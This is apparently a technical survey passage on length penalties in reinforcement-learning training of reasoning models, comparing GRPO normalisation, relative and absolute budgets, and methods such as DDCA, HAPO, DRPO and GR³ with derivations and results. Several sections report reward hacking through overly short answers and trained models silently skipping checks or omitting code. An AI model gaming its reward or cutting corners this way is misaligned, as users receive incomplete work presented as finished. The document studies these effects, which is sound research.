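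### When every response is correct

The weight on the length term is supposed to control how much brevity counts. Under GRPO it often has no effect. Suppose every response in a group is correct, so that each reward is 1 + w · s, where s is the length score and w its weight. Subtracting the mean removes the 1, and the advantage is

Aᵢ = w · (sᵢ − mean of s) / (w · (standard deviation of s) + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Unless w is so small that ε matters, it cancels. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, derive this for a penalty on one part of the response, and the algebra is the same for any length score.

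For the first row of the table, the rewards are 1.1, 1.05, 1 and 0.9 when w is 0.2, and 1.001, 1.0005, 1 and 0.999 when w is 0.002. Both sets give advantages of 1.18, 0.51, −0.17 and −1.52. An absolute per-token penalty of any size gives the same advantages.

The division also cancels most fixes to the length score. Mu and colleagues train with GRPO, so in an all-correct group their fixed divisor cancels out, except where the clipping applies. The division removes nearly all of the effect of tanh. For the group with the 30,000-token response, the advantages are 0.64, 0.58, 0.52 and −1.73 with tanh, and 0.63, 0.58, 0.52 and −1.73 without it.

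Groups often contain only correct or only incorrect answers. When Mu and colleagues sampled eight responses to each problem in DeepScaleR-40K, a popular training set of competition mathematics, only 46.9 percent of the problems produced both kinds. The share with only correct answers should grow as a model improves.

In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report results that fit this account. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with Arora and Zanette's length term at four weights. On MATH500, where the original model averaged 5,042 tokens, the trained models averaged 1,193 at a weight of 0.05, 1,228 at 0.1, 1,135 at 0.2 and 1,069 at 0.4. Increasing the weight eightfold reduced the average length by only about 10 percent.

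The penalty's weight still matters in mixed groups, where length is weighed against correctness. Chang and colleagues compared penalties of 0.0002 and 0.0005 per token over 250 steps of GRPO. The smaller penalty gave 4.0 percent better accuracy but a 4.4 percent smaller reduction in length.

The simplest fix is to skip dividing by the standard deviation. Kimi Team and colleagues only subtract the mean reward, so in their training a weight of 0.2 has a hundred times the effect of one of 0.002. Chang and colleagues instead use DAPO, which discards all-correct groups. That restores the weight's effect, but it also removes the problems on which the model could most safely give short answers. Their DAPO runs reached in 50 steps a length that took GRPO 600. They credit this mainly to DAPO's separate penalty on overlong responses, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of discarding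 groups.

### What relative length gets right

Rewarding relative length still shortens responses. When the responses in a group range from 9,000 to 11,000 tokens, training makes the 9,000-token response more likely and the 11,000-token one less likely, so responses in the next groups are a little shorter on average.

Scoring length relative to the other samples also means the designer doesn't have to choose a target. A designer who sets a limit of 4,000 tokens has to know that 4,000 tokens are enough for every prompt at every stage of training. A relative score instead rewards the policy for solving a prompt in fewer tokens than it usually takes.

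The ablation in ERR+ isolates the length term. The full method first rewards correct responses in which the model's uncertainty about the next token falls sharply, then applies the relative length score in a second phase. The second phase alone cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average length over five benchmarks from 6,818 tokens to 5,465, and accuracy hardly changed, from 63.0 to 62.9 percent. The best of four seeds with the full method reached 68.4 percent with 5,450 tokens, and the average was 66.1 percent with 5,794 tokens. So the length term shortened responses, but the gain in accuracy depended on the first phase.

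The timing of the length term seems to matter. Applying both rewards from the beginning gave only 62.6 percent and 6,459 tokens. Kimi Team and colleagues also train without their length reward at first, because it slowed early progress. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes GRPO-λ, whose designers found that length penalties can make accuracy collapse abruptly, often early in training. They apply the penalty only to the prompts the model answers most reliably.

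### Where the defence fails

A relative length reward depends only on differences in length between samples. Suppose each response in the 9,000-to-11,000-token group reaches its answer and then uses 4,000 tokens to recheck it. The derivations before that take 5,000, 5,500, 6,000 and 7,000 tokens, and the length scores are the same as they would be without the rechecking. Training therefore favours the shorter derivations and puts no direct pressure on the rechecking.

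Shared padding is plausible. Chang and colleagues found that in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, 39.8 percent of the reasoning in correct responses came after the model first stated its final answer. When they penalised only that part, its share of the reasoning fell to 14.2 percent. The share was 21.9 percent in a model trained with Arora and Zanette's relative penalty and 27.8 percent in one trained on token budgets. Shared padding is therefore a problem for any method that counts all tokens alike, and relative scores do not handle it especially badly.

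Only relative scores have the weakness that the penalty per token shrinks as the spread in length grows. Under the Kimi formula with a weight of 0.2 and a spread of 2,000 tokens, 1,000 extra tokens lower the reward by 0.1. If all the responses become ten times longer, the spread is 20,000 and 1,000 extra tokens lower the reward by 0.01. So if another part of the reward rises by a fixed amount per token, as the score from a judge that prefers long answers might, the length penalty offsets less of that increase as the responses grow.

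When responses run from 90 to 110 tokens, each extra token lowers the score by 0.01, a hundred times more than when they run from 9,000 to 11,000. The score sets no length at which a response is short enough. Liu and colleagues observed that with the relative reward, training accuracy at first fell while the total reward rose, which they interpret as reward hacking through overly short answers. On MATH500, their 7-billion-parameter model's response length fell from 4,017 tokens to 780, and its accuracy fell from 92.6 to 89.4 percent.

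The group's mean length can also be a poor measure of difficulty, because the policy may currently write far more than the prompt needs. If a model writes 5,000 tokens for 1 + 1 in every sample, the mean makes 1 + 1 look hard. The model's success rate is a better guide. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the Adaptive Length Penalty, which samples several responses to a prompt and penalises length more if most of them are correct.

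### Shorter wrong answers

Liu and colleagues object that the Kimi formula encourages all responses to be shorter, including wrong ones, and that this could make reward hacking worse. The formula gives no bonus for a short wrong answer, so the objection applies only to wrong answers longer than the group's midpoint. It is most serious on a hard prompt where every answer is wrong. Answers with lengths of 9,000, 9,500, 10,000 and 11,000 then receive rewards of 0, 0, 0 and −0.5, which GRPO turns into advantages of 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73. Training makes the three shorter wrong answers more likely and discourages the longest attempt at a problem the model can't yet solve.

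The evidence is limited. Liu and colleagues didn't train with the Kimi formula. Li and colleagues did, and their run collapsed. They blame this on adding a length term without restricting it to correct answers. ERR+ also penalises long wrong answers, with the cutoff at the mean length instead of the midpoint, and still reports good results, although only after its first phase.

Encouraging longer wrong answers doesn't clearly help either. Liu and colleagues tried this in a variant of their method, to promote exploration. The variant averaged 59.5 percent on four benchmarks, against 60.3 percent without the encouragement. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the averages were 74.0 and 75.4 percent. Leaving length out of the reward for wrong answers, as Arora and Zanette do, looks safer.

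### Side effects in Qwen3-4B

In a 2026 experiment, two researchers looked for side effects of a standardised length penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model, on 2,400 mathematics problems with eight responses per prompt. They used Arora and Zanette's reward and leave-one-out baseline but did not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so α kept its effect. The main run used α = 0.4 for 100 steps, and a control run used α = 0. They trained their most compressed model for another 60 steps at α = 0.6. The shortest outputs were about 15 percent of the original length.

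Training did not collapse, and accuracy on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition, did not noticeably drop. But the accuracy test used only one response to each of 30 problems, so it could have missed a drop of several percentage points.

The clearest side effect was a tendency to take shortcuts. The researchers gave the model a 2,500-token text with one misspelled word and asked how many spelling errors it contained. The original model checked the text word by word and was right 94 percent of the time, while the model trained with α = 0.4 was right 84 percent of the time. In half of its failures, the trained model had checked whole paragraphs at once and found no errors. When asked to work step by step, it went back to checking each word. Some of the change may come from reinforcement learning in general, because the comparison was with the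 original model.

In another test, the model had to move one method out of a class and return the whole revised class. The most compressed model often stopped where the method had been and left out everything after it. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method also needed editing, performance recovered fully. The model was therefore omitting code that it only had to copy. A language model that read the reasoning could not predict when this would happen.

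Other changes were harmless or even welcome. When a planted hint changed the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, the penalised model was more likely to state in its reasoning that it had used the hint. Shorter reasoning explained at most 41 percent of that increase at the strongest penalty. Arora and Zanette had reported the opposite, but their keyword search counted mentions of the hint even if the model rejected it. On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, refusals became curter but not much more frequent. In 100 ordinary chats, a judge saw no clear difference in confusion, tone, hallucination or the amount of information.

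The experiment had no run with an absolute length penalty, so its findings are about pressure to be brief and don't show that comparing lengths within a group caused any of the side effects.

### Absolute token budgets

The alternative is to fix a number of tokens in advance. The crudest version cuts off every response at that limit and treats the unfinished ones as wrong. DAPO's penalty is gentler. It starts at zero some way below the limit and grows linearly to −1 at the limit. Aggarwal and Welleck's method, L1, writes a token budget into each prompt. In Liu and colleagues' setup of one version, a response loses 0.0003 for every token it is over or under the budget. Liu and colleagues' own method, Laser, gives a correct response a bonus of 0.5 if it stays within a target length.

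A length budget stops rewarding further shortening once every response is within it. With a Laser target of 4,096 tokens, four correct responses of 90 to 110 tokens all get the bonus, so length no longer affects the update. Length also has no effect when all four responses are 9,000 to 11,000 tokens long, because they all miss the bonus, even though these responses need to be shorter. A step-shaped budget works only if some of the samples already fall below it, whereas the relative score would still favour the shortest of these long responses.

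Li and colleagues compared fixed limits with Arora and Zanette's relative penalty after 800 training steps, using MATH500 and the harder AIME 2024 as benchmarks.

| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a length term | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Cut-off at 4K tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Cut-off at 8K tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
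| Relative penalty, weight 0.01 | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
| Relative penalty, weight 0.2 | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |

The fixed limits hurt performance on the hard problems, while the relative penalty hurt it on the easier ones. The relative penalty did adapt to difficulty, shortening AIME responses by about a quarter or less and MATH500 responses by more than three quarters. But it shortened responses to the easy problems too much, probably because these problems produce many all-correct groups, where only length distinguishes the responses.

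Liu and colleagues saw the same damage from cut-offs. Across four benchmarks, a limit of 8,192 tokens reduced average response length by 71 percent and accuracy by only 1.6 points, but accuracy on AIME fell by 4.1 points. Before training, more than 75 percent of AIME responses exceeded the limit, compared with 15 percent of MATH500 responses.

Which approach does better depends partly on who runs the test. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, Laser with a target of 4,096 tokens scored 58.7 percent with 3,636 tokens, while the best relative run scored 55.1 percent with 3,402. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, on a different set of benchmarks, Laser with a target of 2,048 scored 63.0 percent with 6,006 tokens, and the relative term alone scored 62.9 percent with 5,465. Jiang and colleagues trained on GSM8K, where the original model's responses averaged about 2,000 tokens, so a 2,048-token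 target may have had little effect.

Liu and colleagues' extended method, Laser-D, adapts the length budget during training. It sorts prompts into easy, medium and hard by how many of the sampled responses are correct. About every 20 steps, it tests the policy on a small set of problems and sets each level's target to the shortest length expected to yield at least one complete, correct response per group. The testing adds 3.5 percent to the computation. The best version scored 60.3 percent with 3,520 tokens, better than any fixed target of similar length. Its targets for hard problems stayed near the maximum throughout training, while those for medium ones fell from over 10,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000.

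Kimi Team and colleagues combine the two approaches in a separate final phase meant to produce a model with short reasoning. They keep the relative length reward and sharply reduce the maximum response length. The reward then distinguishes by length between the responses that finish, and the limit caps the length they all share.

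## Combining a length term with correctness

Most length rewards are added to a reward for correctness. The trainer then subtracts the group's mean total reward, which includes wrong answers as well as correct ones. While most answers are wrong, the mean is low and any correct answer scores above it. As the model improves, the mean rises and can exceed the reward of a correct answer that was penalized for its length. Training then makes that answer less likely.

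### The two-thirds threshold

*Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) reports this effect in Metis-1.6 Logos, a 10-billion-parameter model that a single researcher built from scratch. A correct response earned 1 if it was no longer than the median correct response in its group, and 1 − λ if it was longer, where λ was 0.5. A wrong response earned 0.

Let p be the share of correct responses in the group, and q the share of those that count as short. The group's mean reward is p · [1 − λ(1 − q)], so the advantage of a long correct response is

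A = (1 − λ) − p · [1 − λ(1 − q)]

This is negative whenever p exceeds (1 − λ) / [1 − λ(1 − q)]. The median split makes q one half, so with λ at 0.5 the threshold is 0.5/0.75, or two thirds. Vollmer then divides by a scale computed over the whole batch, which cannot change the sign. The table gives the advantages for groups of 16 before that division.

| Correct responses | Group mean | Short correct | Long correct | Wrong |
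|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.19 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.03 | −0.47 |
| 12 | 0.56 | 0.44 | −0.06 | −0.56 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | – |

A smaller λ raises the threshold, to 95 percent when λ is 0.1 and 99.5 percent when it is 0.01, but never to 100 percent. In an all-correct group, the longer half always has a negative advantage of −λ/2. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel λ and make that advantage −1.

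### Why another baseline would not help

The reward itself causes long correct answers to lose probability. Vollmer blames the subtraction of the group mean, but a baseline doesn't change the expected update. Without one, short correct answers would have an advantage of 1, long correct ones 0.5 and wrong ones 0. No advantage would be negative, but long correct answers would still lose probability on average once the policy's mean reward passed 0.5, because the update would push short ones up twice as hard and the probabilities have to sum to 1.

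λ is too large in this reward. Suppose the model can solve a problem with a long derivation that always works or a short one that works 60 percent of the time, and the median length lies between them. With λ at 0.5, the long approach earns 0.5 and the short one averages 0.6, so the reward favours the short approach even though it is 40 percentage points less accurate. With λ at 0.1, the long approach would earn 0.9, and the short one would have to work more than 90 percent of the time to earn more.

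Discouraging length on easy prompts can hurt performance on harder ones, even where short answers to the easy prompts are reliable. The same weights produce the long derivations that harder prompts need, so the model may shorten those too.

### What happened in training

Vollmer used this reward to train a specialist on mathematics and science questions. An earlier stage of reinforcement learning had already greatly shortened the starting checkpoint's reasoning. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and HMMT is a mathematics competition for school students.

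| Checkpoint | GPQA Diamond (%) | Median tokens on GPQA | HMMT February 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 35.86 | 978 | 12.12 |
| Step 40 | 43.94 | 1,122 | 36.36 |
| Step 50 | 41.41 | 1,002 | 42.42 |
| Step 78 | 34.34 | 676 | 24.24 |

By step 78, the average group was more than 56.7 percent correct, and groups for the easier prompts were above two thirds correct. The rise and fall fit the formula. Early on, when most groups were below the threshold, long correct answers still gained probability, and the median answer got slightly longer. Vollmer argues that short reasoning was not in itself the problem, because at step 40 the model did well with about 1,100 tokens.

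This is suggestive, but there was no control run with a smaller λ or without the length reward. The samples are also small. The HMMT scores are consistent with one attempt at each of 33 problems, so the drop is from 14 correct answers at step 50 to 8 at step 78.

Vollmer's fix replaces any negative advantage of a correct response with zero. In the group with 12 correct responses, the advantages of the long correct responses rise from −0.06 to 0 and the others don't change. This weakens the pressure on long answers but does not remove it, because the advantages in that group now average 0.023 instead of zero, so a long correct answer is still below average. For large groups above the threshold, which stays at two thirds, the remaining pressure is p/2 times the original, or between a third and a half of it.

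There is still a reason to clamp, since it avoids pushing directly against correct text. In a neural network, pushing down one sampled derivation also lowers the probability of other texts that share its steps, and the lost probability may go to wrong answers. Vollmer did not rerun the reasoning specialist with the clamp, so whether it would have prevented the failure is unknown. Three other specialists did train with the clamp, but only for 2, 18 and 20 steps. The general-knowledge specialist trained for 18 steps, and its score rose from 12.12 to 33.33 percent on HMMT but fell from 33.33 to 25.00 percent on AIME.

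### The dilution argument

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, find a different fault in the shared average. They consider a reward of 1 − γL for a correct response of L tokens and 0 for a wrong one. If n of the G responses are correct and those have an average length of L̄, a correct response has the advantage

Aᵢ = (1 − n/G) − γ · (Lᵢ − (n/G) · L̄)

Peng and colleagues interpret the last bracket as a comparison with a length that is too short. Wrong answers carry no length penalty, so they lower the average. If a quarter of the responses are correct and those average 4,000 tokens, a correct response seems to be compared with a length of 1,000 tokens. They conclude that the shared average penalises correct answers too heavily for their length.

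The same formula can be rearranged as

Aᵢ = (1 − n/G) · (1 − γL̄) − γ · (Lᵢ − L̄)

Here the length comparison uses the undiluted average. The difference in advantage between two correct responses is γ times their difference in length, and wrong answers don't affect it. The first term, the credit for being correct, shrinks instead. In a group of four with two correct responses of 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, two wrong ones, and γ at 0.0001, the advantages of the correct responses differ by 0.2.

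| Response | No length term | One shared average | Length averaged over correct responses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Correct, 6,000 tokens | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Each wrong one | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.50 |

The two correct responses are 0.20 apart in both of the last two columns. But under the shared average, the gap between a typical correct response and a wrong one is 0.5 instead of 1. If the correct responses averaged 500 tokens, the gap would be 0.95. The shared average therefore makes correctness count for less on prompts that need long answers, which are usually the hard ones.

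Dividing by the group's standard deviation does turn this into an excessive length penalty. The smaller gap reduces the standard deviation, so the difference of 0.20 becomes 0.77 with the shared average and 0.40 with separate ones. The complaint's conclusion is therefore correct under GRPO, but the cause is this division rather than the diluted average.

### Averaging length over correct answers only

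Peng and colleagues' remedy is Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA). It works in three steps:

- Compute the usual leave-one-out advantage from correctness alone.
- Score each correct response's length as Arora and Zanette do, and subtract the average score of the other correct responses.
- Multiply the result by the group's share of correct answers and by a weight β, and subtract it from the first advantage.

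Wrong answers get no length term. Multiplying by the share of correct answers weakens the length pressure on hard prompts.

They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 2,470 competition problems, with eight responses per prompt. The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B are below, with average token counts in brackets. The averages also cover MATH500 and AMC 2023, another school competition.

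| Training | GSM8K accuracy | AIME 2025 accuracy | Average over four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 (1,683) | 21.9 (12,158) | 65.0 (6,612) |
| RLOO without a length term | 85.1 (1,921) | 25.0 (11,202) | 68.1 (6,061) |
| GRPO with a linear penalty | 76.1 (421) | 23.3 (10,160) | 64.6 (4,747) |
| DDCA | 85.0 (1,211) | 26.5 (9,616) | 68.5 (4,908) |

DDCA kept the accuracy of plain RLOO while using 19 percent fewer tokens. On DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model already trained with reinforcement learning, DDCA scored 72.2 percent with 3,095 tokens, while RLOO scored 72.5 percent with 4,182.

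Peng and colleagues also argue that a fixed penalty is too harsh on hard problems and too lenient on easy ones. In their own table, however, the linear penalty did more harm on the easier benchmark, scoring 9 points below RLOO on GSM8K and 1.7 points below it on AIME. Groups in which every answer is correct probably explain this, as they did for Arora and Zanette's penalty on MATH500.

An ablation also counts against the idea that dilution over-penalises length. When the average was taken over the whole group again, the model wrote more, using 3,973 tokens instead of 3,248 on MATH500 and 11,111 instead of 9,616 on AIME. Peng and colleagues' explanation that dilution weakens the pressure for brevity contradicts their earlier derivation. Part of the difference may come from the leave-one-out formula, which multiplies every difference in length score among n correct responses by n/(n − 1). This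 factor is 2 when only two responses are correct, compared with 8/7 over a whole group of eight.

Scaling by the share of correct answers seems to matter more for accuracy. Removing it lowered the AIME score from 26.5 to 21.9 percent, the same as before training, but hardly changed the MATH500 score. With scaling but a shared average, the AIME score was 25.4 percent.

### Counting misleading signals

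Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DRPO*, make the same complaint as Vollmer, but about a wider range of rewards. In their opening example, three of six responses are correct, and these three have 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens. A length penalty reduces their rewards to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, and the advantage of the longest falls from 1 to −0.17 (−0.18 if calculated with the same standard deviation formula as the 1). Arora and Zanette's formula gives the same rewards with a weight of 1. With a weight of 0.2, the longest correct response would still have an advantage of 0.86.

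In their appendix, Li, Chen and colleagues compare six reward designs on one constructed group of ten responses. Eight are correct and range from 1,200 to 6,400 tokens. The other two are wrong and have 1,200 and 1,300 tokens. They count every negative advantage on a correct response as a misleading signal.

| Reward | Correct responses with a negative advantage | Lowest advantage of a correct response | Advantages of the wrong responses |
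|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette, weight 0.4 | 1 | −0.02 | −0.72, −0.72 |
| Adaptive Length Penalty | 1 | −0.32 | −1.92, −1.90 |
| HAPO | 6 | −0.10 | −1.57, −1.12 |
| L1-Max, limit of 4,000 tokens | 2 | −1.48 | −1.48, −1.48 |
| ShorterBetter | 2 | −2.53 | −0.35, −0.28 |
| Laser-D | 1 | −0.25 | −1.94, −1.94 |

This count is a poor guide to which design is worst, because it depends on the baseline. HAPO does worst on it, with a wrong direction in 6 of 10 cases, but its six negative values are all small. Ranking a correct response no higher than a wrong one is a more serious fault, because no choice of baseline can fix it. ShorterBetter has this fault because it deducts a fixed amount for every token by which a response, right or wrong, differs in length from the shortest correct one. The 3,600-token correct response therefore gets −0.56, less than either wrong response. L1-Max gives the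 6,400-token correct response the same reward as a wrong one. The other four designs, including HAPO, rank every correct response in this group above every wrong one.

### HAPO and the shortest earlier answer

Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025) wanted to avoid the faults of both batch-relative and fixed-reference rewards. In *HAPO*, their reward compares each response's length with h, the length of the shortest correct response the model has given to the same problem so far in training.

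The length score is cos(π/2 · L/h), where L is the response's length and h is the record, the length of the shortest correct response to that problem so far. The angle is capped at π. The score is positive when a response is shorter than the record, 0 when it matches and negative when it is longer. It cannot fall below −0.7 for a correct response or rise above 0 for a wrong one, so a short wrong answer gets neither a bonus nor a penalty. The score is 0 until the model has solved the problem once. If the first correct answer has 500 tokens and a later one has 167, the later one gets a length score of 0.87 and sets a new record.

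The floor explains the six negative values in the table. A correct response reaches it when its length is about 1.5 times the record. With a record of 1,200 tokens, the responses of 1,900 and 6,400 tokens both earn 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, just below the group's mean of 0.33. HAPO therefore doesn't favor shorter responses among correct ones longer than 1.5 times the record. Because the record can only fall, one lucky short guess may keep every normal answer to that problem at the floor for the rest of the run.

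Huang and colleagues used HAPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B on 2,000 problems for five epochs, so each problem had at most four comparisons with its own past results. Average accuracy on GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME 2024 fell from 64.1 to 62.2 percent, and average response length fell from 7,710 to 3,937 tokens. The same run without the length term reached 66.0 percent with 5,674 tokens, so part of the reduction in length came from training itself. Arora and Zanette's relative penalty gave 62.5 percent with 4,856 tokens, which makes HAPO's responses 19 percent shorter at about the same accuracy.

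Cutting the weight of the length term from 1 to 0.1 left the average length at 3,934 tokens but lowered accuracy to 59.0 percent. Huang and colleagues suspect the cause is GRPO's normalisation, which cancels the weight in groups where every answer is correct. That explains the unchanged length better than the lost accuracy. In Li, Chen and colleagues' own HAPO runs, smaller weights gave a better balance of accuracy and length, so the effect may not be stable.

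### Positive weights for every correct answer

Decoupled Reward Policy Optimization (DRPO), the method that Li, Chen and colleagues propose, doesn't use a group advantage at all. It raises the average log-probability per token of correct responses and separately lowers that of wrong ones, with the most weight on the wrong responses the model finds most likely. A constraint limits how far each update moves the policy. Length affects only the weights of the correct responses:

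weight = exp((1 − L/C)/λ) / (average of the same expression over the correct responses)

C is the maximum length, and λ here sets how strongly the weights favour short answers, with smaller values favouring them more. With C at 8,000 tokens and λ at 0.1, the correct responses in the opening example get weights of 1.86, 0.99 and 0.15. With λ at 0.5, they get 1.20, 1.06 and 0.73. No correct response gets a negative weight, and wrong responses cannot affect the relative weights of correct ones.

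Li, Chen and colleagues trained each method for up to 1,000 steps with an 8,000-token limit and tested it on GSM8K, MATH500, OlympiadBench and AIME. These are the averages at each method's best trade-off.

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette | 56.7% (2,531 tokens) | 69.2% (2,649) |
| Adaptive Length Penalty | 60.6% (3,494) | 67.9% (2,170) |
| HAPO | 53.4% (1,791) | 59.6% (1,717) |
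| DRPO | 62.4% (1,527) | 71.4% (1,502) |

DRPO was the most accurate method and produced the shortest responses. Some of its lead probably comes from DisCO, the training method it builds on, which has a different objective from the RLOO and GRPO used for the others. Compared with DisCO alone, DRPO halved the 7B model's responses from 3,053 tokens to 1,502 and lowered its accuracy by 2.6 percent. On logic puzzles, it shortened the 1.5B model's responses by a third without losing accuracy.

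Keeping every weight positive did not fully protect hard problems. Li, Chen and colleagues use a score equal to the relative saving in length minus ten times the relative loss of accuracy. For the 1.5B model, DRPO's score was negative on AIME and positive on the other three benchmarks at every setting of λ. A correct answer with a weight of 0.15 is reinforced far less than one with a weight of 1.86, so the model still learns to prefer short answers.

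### Normalising each reward separately

Another approach keeps the group average but computes it separately for each reward. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, subtract the group mean from the correctness reward and divide by its standard deviation, do the same for the length reward, add the two results, and normalise the sum over the batch. They do this because GRPO normalises the summed reward within the group, so a group of two responses gets the same pair of advantages however far apart their totals are.

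Normalising the correctness and length rewards separately does not stop long correct responses from getting a negative total. Suppose a fraction p of responses are correct, half of those are within the length limit, and only that half earns the length reward. A long correct response then gets √((1 − p)/p) for correctness and −√(p/(2 − p)) for length. With equal weights, the sum is negative when p exceeds two thirds, the same threshold as in Vollmer's proof.

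Experiments still support combining the length term with correctness. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B with a 4,000-token target and tried two length rewards, one for every response within the target and one for only the correct ones. Before training, the model scored 55.4 percent on AIME 2024 and exceeded the target in 85.6 percent of its responses.

| Length reward | Method | AIME accuracy | Over 4,000 tokens |
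|---|---|---|---|
| Any short response | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Any short response | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Short and correct only | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Short and correct only | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Restricting the length reward to correct responses improved both methods by 3 to 5 points, about as much as changing the normalisation did. Lowering the weight of the unrestricted length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. In the run with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length score became nearly perfect within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped.

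They also found that GRPO can fail when it no longer divides by the standard deviation. On a tool-calling task, this version produced the required format 0 percent of the time, against 76 percent for ordinary GRPO and 81 percent for GDPO. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so without any normalisation, correctness probably outweighed format. Rewards that aren't normalised need weights that account for their different ranges.

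### Multiplying instead of adding

Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³) is the method that Li and colleagues presented at the ICML 2026 conference, in the same work as their comparison of cut-offs and relative penalties. It multiplies the task reward R by a factor that falls with length:

reward = R / (1 + α · L/L̄)

L̄ is the average length over the whole group, and α sets the strength. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so the model cannot make up for an error by being brief. Li and colleagues show that, for right-or-wrong rewards, multiplying by the length term is equivalent to an additive penalty restricted to correct answers. Any advantage over Arora and Zanette's penalty in that case must therefore come from other choices, such as dividing by the mean length instead of the standard deviation.

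Whether the length term is added or multiplied matters when a judge gives scores between 0 and 1. An additive penalty lowers scores of 0.2 and 0.9 by the same amount, while GR³ multiplies the score and so lowers the 0.9 by 4.5 times as much. Restricting an additive penalty to good responses would require a cut-off score. Li and colleagues tried several cut-offs in chat training, and all of them led to very short responses and lower rewards than GRPO.

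They choose α by a rule about signs. A response with the group's highest task reward and average length should not have a negative advantage, which requires

R_max / (1 + α) ≥ group mean of the rescaled rewards

During a short trial at the start of training, they measure how often groups meet this condition and choose the largest α for which at least 99.9 percent do. This gave 0.33 for mathematics and code but only 0.00133 for chat. The gap makes sense because a judge's scores for several chat responses tend to be close together, so a small deduction is enough to push the best one below the mean.

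The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B on mathematics are below, with average tokens in brackets.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.4 (13,213) | 57.1 (11,079) | 60.1 (7,923) |
| AIME 2025 | 39.4 (14,032) | 44.7 (12,540) | 46.9 (8,582) |
| AMC 2023 | 89.8 (6,385) | 90.3 (7,256) | 93.0 (3,090) |
| MATH500 | 92.1 (3,994) | 92.1 (5,006) | 94.0 (1,764) |

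GR³ was more accurate than GRPO with 28 to 65 percent fewer tokens. Li and colleagues suggest that shorter responses concentrate the training signal on the steps that matter, but they don't test this. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, however, the GR³ model was slightly less accurate, scoring 41.6 percent with 7,504 tokens while GRPO scored 42.4 percent with 10,956.

For chat, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a reward model's scores, using the sigmoid reward of Fu and colleagues. Under GRPO, the Arena-Hard-Auto score rose from 77.2 to 90.6, while the average response doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Under GR³, the score rose to 92.8 and responses averaged 1,178 tokens. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, GRPO lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval, which corrects for length, from 40.1 to 33.9 percent, while GR³ raised it to 44.1 percent.

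### The repairs on one group

The table gives the advantages under each scheme for an example group of 16 responses: six correct ones of 3,000 tokens each, six correct ones of 5,000 and four wrong ones of 4,000. These are the values before any scaling over the batch, and the total is not divided by the group's standard deviation.

| Scheme | Short correct | Long correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
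| Vollmer's reward, λ = 0.5 | 0.44 | −0.06 | −0.56 |
| The same with the clamp | 0.44 | 0 | −0.56 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 1.87 | −0.20 | −2.51 |
| DDCA, β = 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.23 | −0.80 |
| GR³, α = 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.14 | −0.57 |
| Vollmer's reward, λ = 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.19 | −0.71 |

DDCA and GR³ keep the long correct responses well above zero, but so does Vollmer's original reward when λ is 0.1. In all three rows, the length difference is small compared with the difference between right and wrong. If training discourages correct answers, one can therefore try a smaller length weight before changing the algorithm, provided the trainer doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation.

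### When every answer gets the top reward

Li and colleagues prove that GR³ still cannot give every response a positive advantage when all the answers in a group are correct. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so if the task rewards are equal and the lengths differ, some correct responses must have negative advantages. When α is small, these are the responses longer than the average, and reducing α further doesn't change which ones they are.

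Even the weaker condition used to set α fails in such a group. The factor 1/(1 + α · L/L̄) is convex in length, so its average over different lengths is higher than its value at the average length. If half the responses have 3,000 tokens and half have 5,000, the factors are 0.802 and 0.708, with a mean of 0.755, while a response of 4,000 tokens would get 0.752. The condition can hold only if all the responses are equally long.

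Li and colleagues therefore drop these groups from training, as DAPO does. DDCA keeps them and penalises their longer responses. Dropping these groups does not remove the problem entirely. In a group with 15 correct responses out of 16, a correct response twice the average length still gets about −0.1 under GR³ before scaling.

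## Letting a judge compare the samples with one another

The rewards in the last two sections measured length directly. In writing, summarising and research tasks, length also affects the reward indirectly, because many judges prefer longer text. If such a judge compares a policy's samples with one another, the longer samples win more often and training makes them more likely. At the next step, each sample therefore competes with longer ones.

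### Why the pressure does not fade

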